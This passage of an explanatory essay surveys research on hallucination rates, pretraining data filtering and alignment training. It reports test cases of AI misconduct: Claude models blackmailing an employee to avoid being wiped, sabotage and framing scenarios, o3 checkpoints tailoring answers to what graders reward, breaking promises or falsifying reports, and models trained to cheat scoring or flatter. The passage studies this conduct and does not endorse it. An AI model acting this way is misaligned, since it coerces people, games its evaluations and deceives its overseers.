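Post-training can change the rate a lot while size stays fixed. DeepSeek's July version of V4 Flash has the same architecture as the April one, and *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* attributes its gains to further fine-tuning. Artificial Analysis (2026) found no gain in the model's knowledge but less guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) reports a larger drop, from 65% for Kimi K2.5 to 39% for K2.6, both with a trillion parameters. GLM-5's rate was 56 points lower than GLM-4.7's, which Artificial Analysis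 (2026) attributes to GLM-5 declining to answer more often, though the two models differ in size.

The hallucination rate can also be misleading. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), Kimi K3's accuracy was 13 points higher than K2.6's, but its hallucination rate was 12 points higher. Wrong answers rose only from 26% to 28% of all questions, because K3 had fewer questions it couldn't answer but guessed at a larger share of them. A user who asks about a wide range of subjects would see many more right answers and about as many errors as before, though one who asks mostly about obscure subjects might see more errors.

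In October 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, so scores on the current version aren't comparable with those in the table. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%, though its name indicates that it has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small can't store nearly as many facts as a large one, but it can avoid most errors by declining to answer.

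At the test's launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, according to Elon Musk. Among current models, then, size helps a great deal with answering correctly, while declining to answer instead of guessing seems to depend mainly on how the developer trained the model.

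### Changing the pretraining text

Most work on alignment happens after pretraining, but a developer can also start earlier. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, automatically scored pretraining text for problems such as toxic language and personal information, and compared several ways of using the scores. The best method was to label each passage as good or bad. The model learned from both kinds, and a user could get good text by starting the prompt with the "good" label. This method reduced unwanted output up to tenfold with little loss of ability, and worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback. But the models were only about as large as the smallest GPT-2, and a program can recognise toxic language much more easily than dishonesty.

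Filtering pretraining data works well when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons, and saw no damage to unrelated abilities. The models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after pretraining. They could still use the information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Anthropic has studied a reversible version, in which separate modules hold the dangerous knowledge and the developer can switch them off.

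Pretraining text about AI also affects how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models of the same size with different amounts of such text. Extra synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

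*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on Claude models. Its main tests are fictional dilemmas in which the model acts as an agent, using tools such as email to carry out a task. In one, the model learns from a company's emails that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the employee to prevent the wipe. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

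Claude 4 sometimes chose blackmail in tests. Kutasov and colleagues think this was because nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the model relied on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, including from a lot of science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Misalignment also kept falling during reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if the reinforcement learning had caused it.

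To change that starting point, the team continued next-token training of base models on documents written by a language model. Some discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Others were stories about AIs that behaved well, none of which were about blackmail or the other test scenarios. The models then went through a short round of generic chat training. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the team expects more text to lower it further.

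When the team rewrote the same documents as question-and-answer chats, models remembered the constitution less accurately and made up more of it. The team suggests that models usually learn facts from documents and mostly learn how to behave from chats, so chats full of unfamiliar claims may teach them to invent things. This explanation resembles Schulman's criticism of imitation data. Even after training on documents, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, so they hadn't fully adopted the character the documents described.

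The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. The team trained four versions of a small Claude model in environments that reward harmless behaviour, and the three versions previously trained on the documents kept their advantage. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly gentle because the rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents. Anthropic has also used these methods in every released model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests after its full training, but those models differ from earlier ones in many other ways.

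Training on additional text between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning can also change what a model learns from the fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this stage to train models on documents about a specification of how they should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if their documents described different specifications. A developer therefore can't fully judge a fine-tuning dataset without considering the training that came before it.

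### Examples or reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 directly on chats and agent tasks. They began with about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the tests, and kept only responses in which the model did nothing wrong. The model still misbehaved in 15% of test cases, down from 22%. Filtering the responses with the preference model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning worked even less well.

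The researchers then had the model write new responses under hidden instructions that encouraged it to think about its values, and removed the instructions before training. These responses more often explained why the model was refusing. The table compares the datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near copies of the tests, with acceptable behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
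| Near copies, with ethical reasoning as well | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near copies with ethical reasoning, more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice dataset, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model helped the user think it through. The model had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. Yet training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests.

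The model trained on advice also generalised better. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other kinds of behaviour, it misbehaved less than the models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of near copies. Training on near copies of the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misalignment on these separate measures. Among released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near copies and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which weren't trained on near copies.

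Most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers. Claude drafted each answer, then reread it alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without this revision, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the user's question, raised the rate only to 2%. The result resembles LIMA's finding that the quality of examples matters more than their number, but here the researchers tested what the model did in a new situation rather than how much people liked its answers.

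Others at Anthropic are less optimistic about alignment training in general. In an *Interpretability team priorities update* from December 2026, Jack Lindsey writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues' most obvious method also generalised poorly, which they discovered only because they had a separate assessment to check it against. They don't know exactly why the better methods work, they tried them mainly on small and medium-sized models, and they can't rule out misconduct in situations their tests don't cover.

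### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue what its grader rewards instead of what its developers want. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that when the grader rewards the right thing, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal. In one case, a version of a model from late in training had to produce a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt revealed that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

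Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two motives. They made two copies of a model and trained each on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook pages. One copy read that graders reward a particular coding style, f, while developers prefer the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

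$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f).$$

Suppose the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is 50 points, which means the model tends to follow the grader. A model that follows the developer would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both would have a gap near zero. The test uses two copies because a single copy might adopt a style just from reading about it so often.

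The team applied this to several versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When the documents set developers, users and a fictional EU law against each other, without a grader, the gaps stayed small and changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

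It also affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had read that graders reward honesty or that they reward finishing the task. The early version was much less sensitive to this. The same happened in a test where the model would suffer consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

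The researchers checked the measure on models whose motives they knew more about. The safety organisation Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat its scoring. This version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A Kimi model with similar training changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and the measure identified the right target each time on short programming tasks.

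The o3 result is good evidence about a single training run. It doesn't show whether every kind of reinforcement learning has this effect, or how the released o3 behaves, since that model also had safety training. Kutasov and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on harmlessness improved alignment. Alignment improved slightly faster when they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training prompts, even though the tools were no use for the tasks. The amount of reinforcement learning probably matters less than what it rewards and how varied the training situations are.

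Højmark and colleagues' finding weakens any conclusion based on test scores. A model that optimises for its grader's approval may behave well in an alignment test because it predicts that the test rewards good behaviour. Further training against bad behaviour might only change its predictions about what graders reward.

### Where to invest

One argument for spending on stronger base models is that they make alignment easier, because a model that understands people and principles better should need less teaching. Kutasov and colleagues' methods give this some support, since Claude wrote and corrected its own training data and the team expects newer models to need fewer steps. A model that knows more also has fewer chances to be wrong, as with Kimi K3.

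But a model with better understanding doesn't necessarily behave better. DeepSeek's larger V4 model attempted nearly every question it lacked the knowledge to answer, as did the smaller one. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice data because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to misconduct in the tests. Later versions of o3 used what they had read about their graders more than earlier versions did. A better base model may be easier to align if the developer has good data and tests, but it can use its capability equally well to pursue a bad goal.

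The opposing argument is that as models become more capable, the harm they could do grows faster than their alignment improves. Suppose better training cuts serious misconduct from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000, but people hand over 50 times as many tasks. Incidents would then increase fivefold, and each might do more harm if the models had more access. Claude 4 fits part of this argument, because safety training that was good enough for chat was no longer enough once the model could act through tools. Developers now add new kinds of reinforcement learning quickly, so this could easily happen again, but Anthropic had greatly reduced this particular problem by Opus 4.5. Nobody has measured alignment and potential harm on a common scale, so the claim that harm is growing faster remains a judgement. Kutasov and colleagues think that models aren't yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail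 to be catastrophic.

A third view is that developers don't have to choose between capability and alignment, because post-training improves both. Longer reinforcement learning raised both Olmo 3's safety score and its ability to follow instructions. The July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash guessed less and gained 10 points on Artificial Analysis's general index, with no increase in parameters. In these cases, honesty, safety and usefulness mostly improved together.

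The o3 run is the main evidence against this view, since training meant to improve capability also made the model focus more on its grader. The run gives some support to Kaplan's worry that a limit on pretraining loss would push developers towards riskier reinforcement learning. Whether post-training improves both capability and alignment probably depends on the scoring. If correct guesses are rewarded and wrong ones aren't penalised, training will make a model guess more, which will make it look more capable on most benchmarks.

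Compute is rarely a reason to do less alignment training. Olmo 3's main pretraining run used about 1.8 million times as many tokens as the advice dataset, and even the 85 million tokens of near copies would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining run. Most of the effort goes into finding out which data works. Kutasov and colleagues needed many rounds of experiments, and tests that didn't resemble their training data, to learn that 3 million tokens of advice were a better choice than 85 million tokens of near copies.
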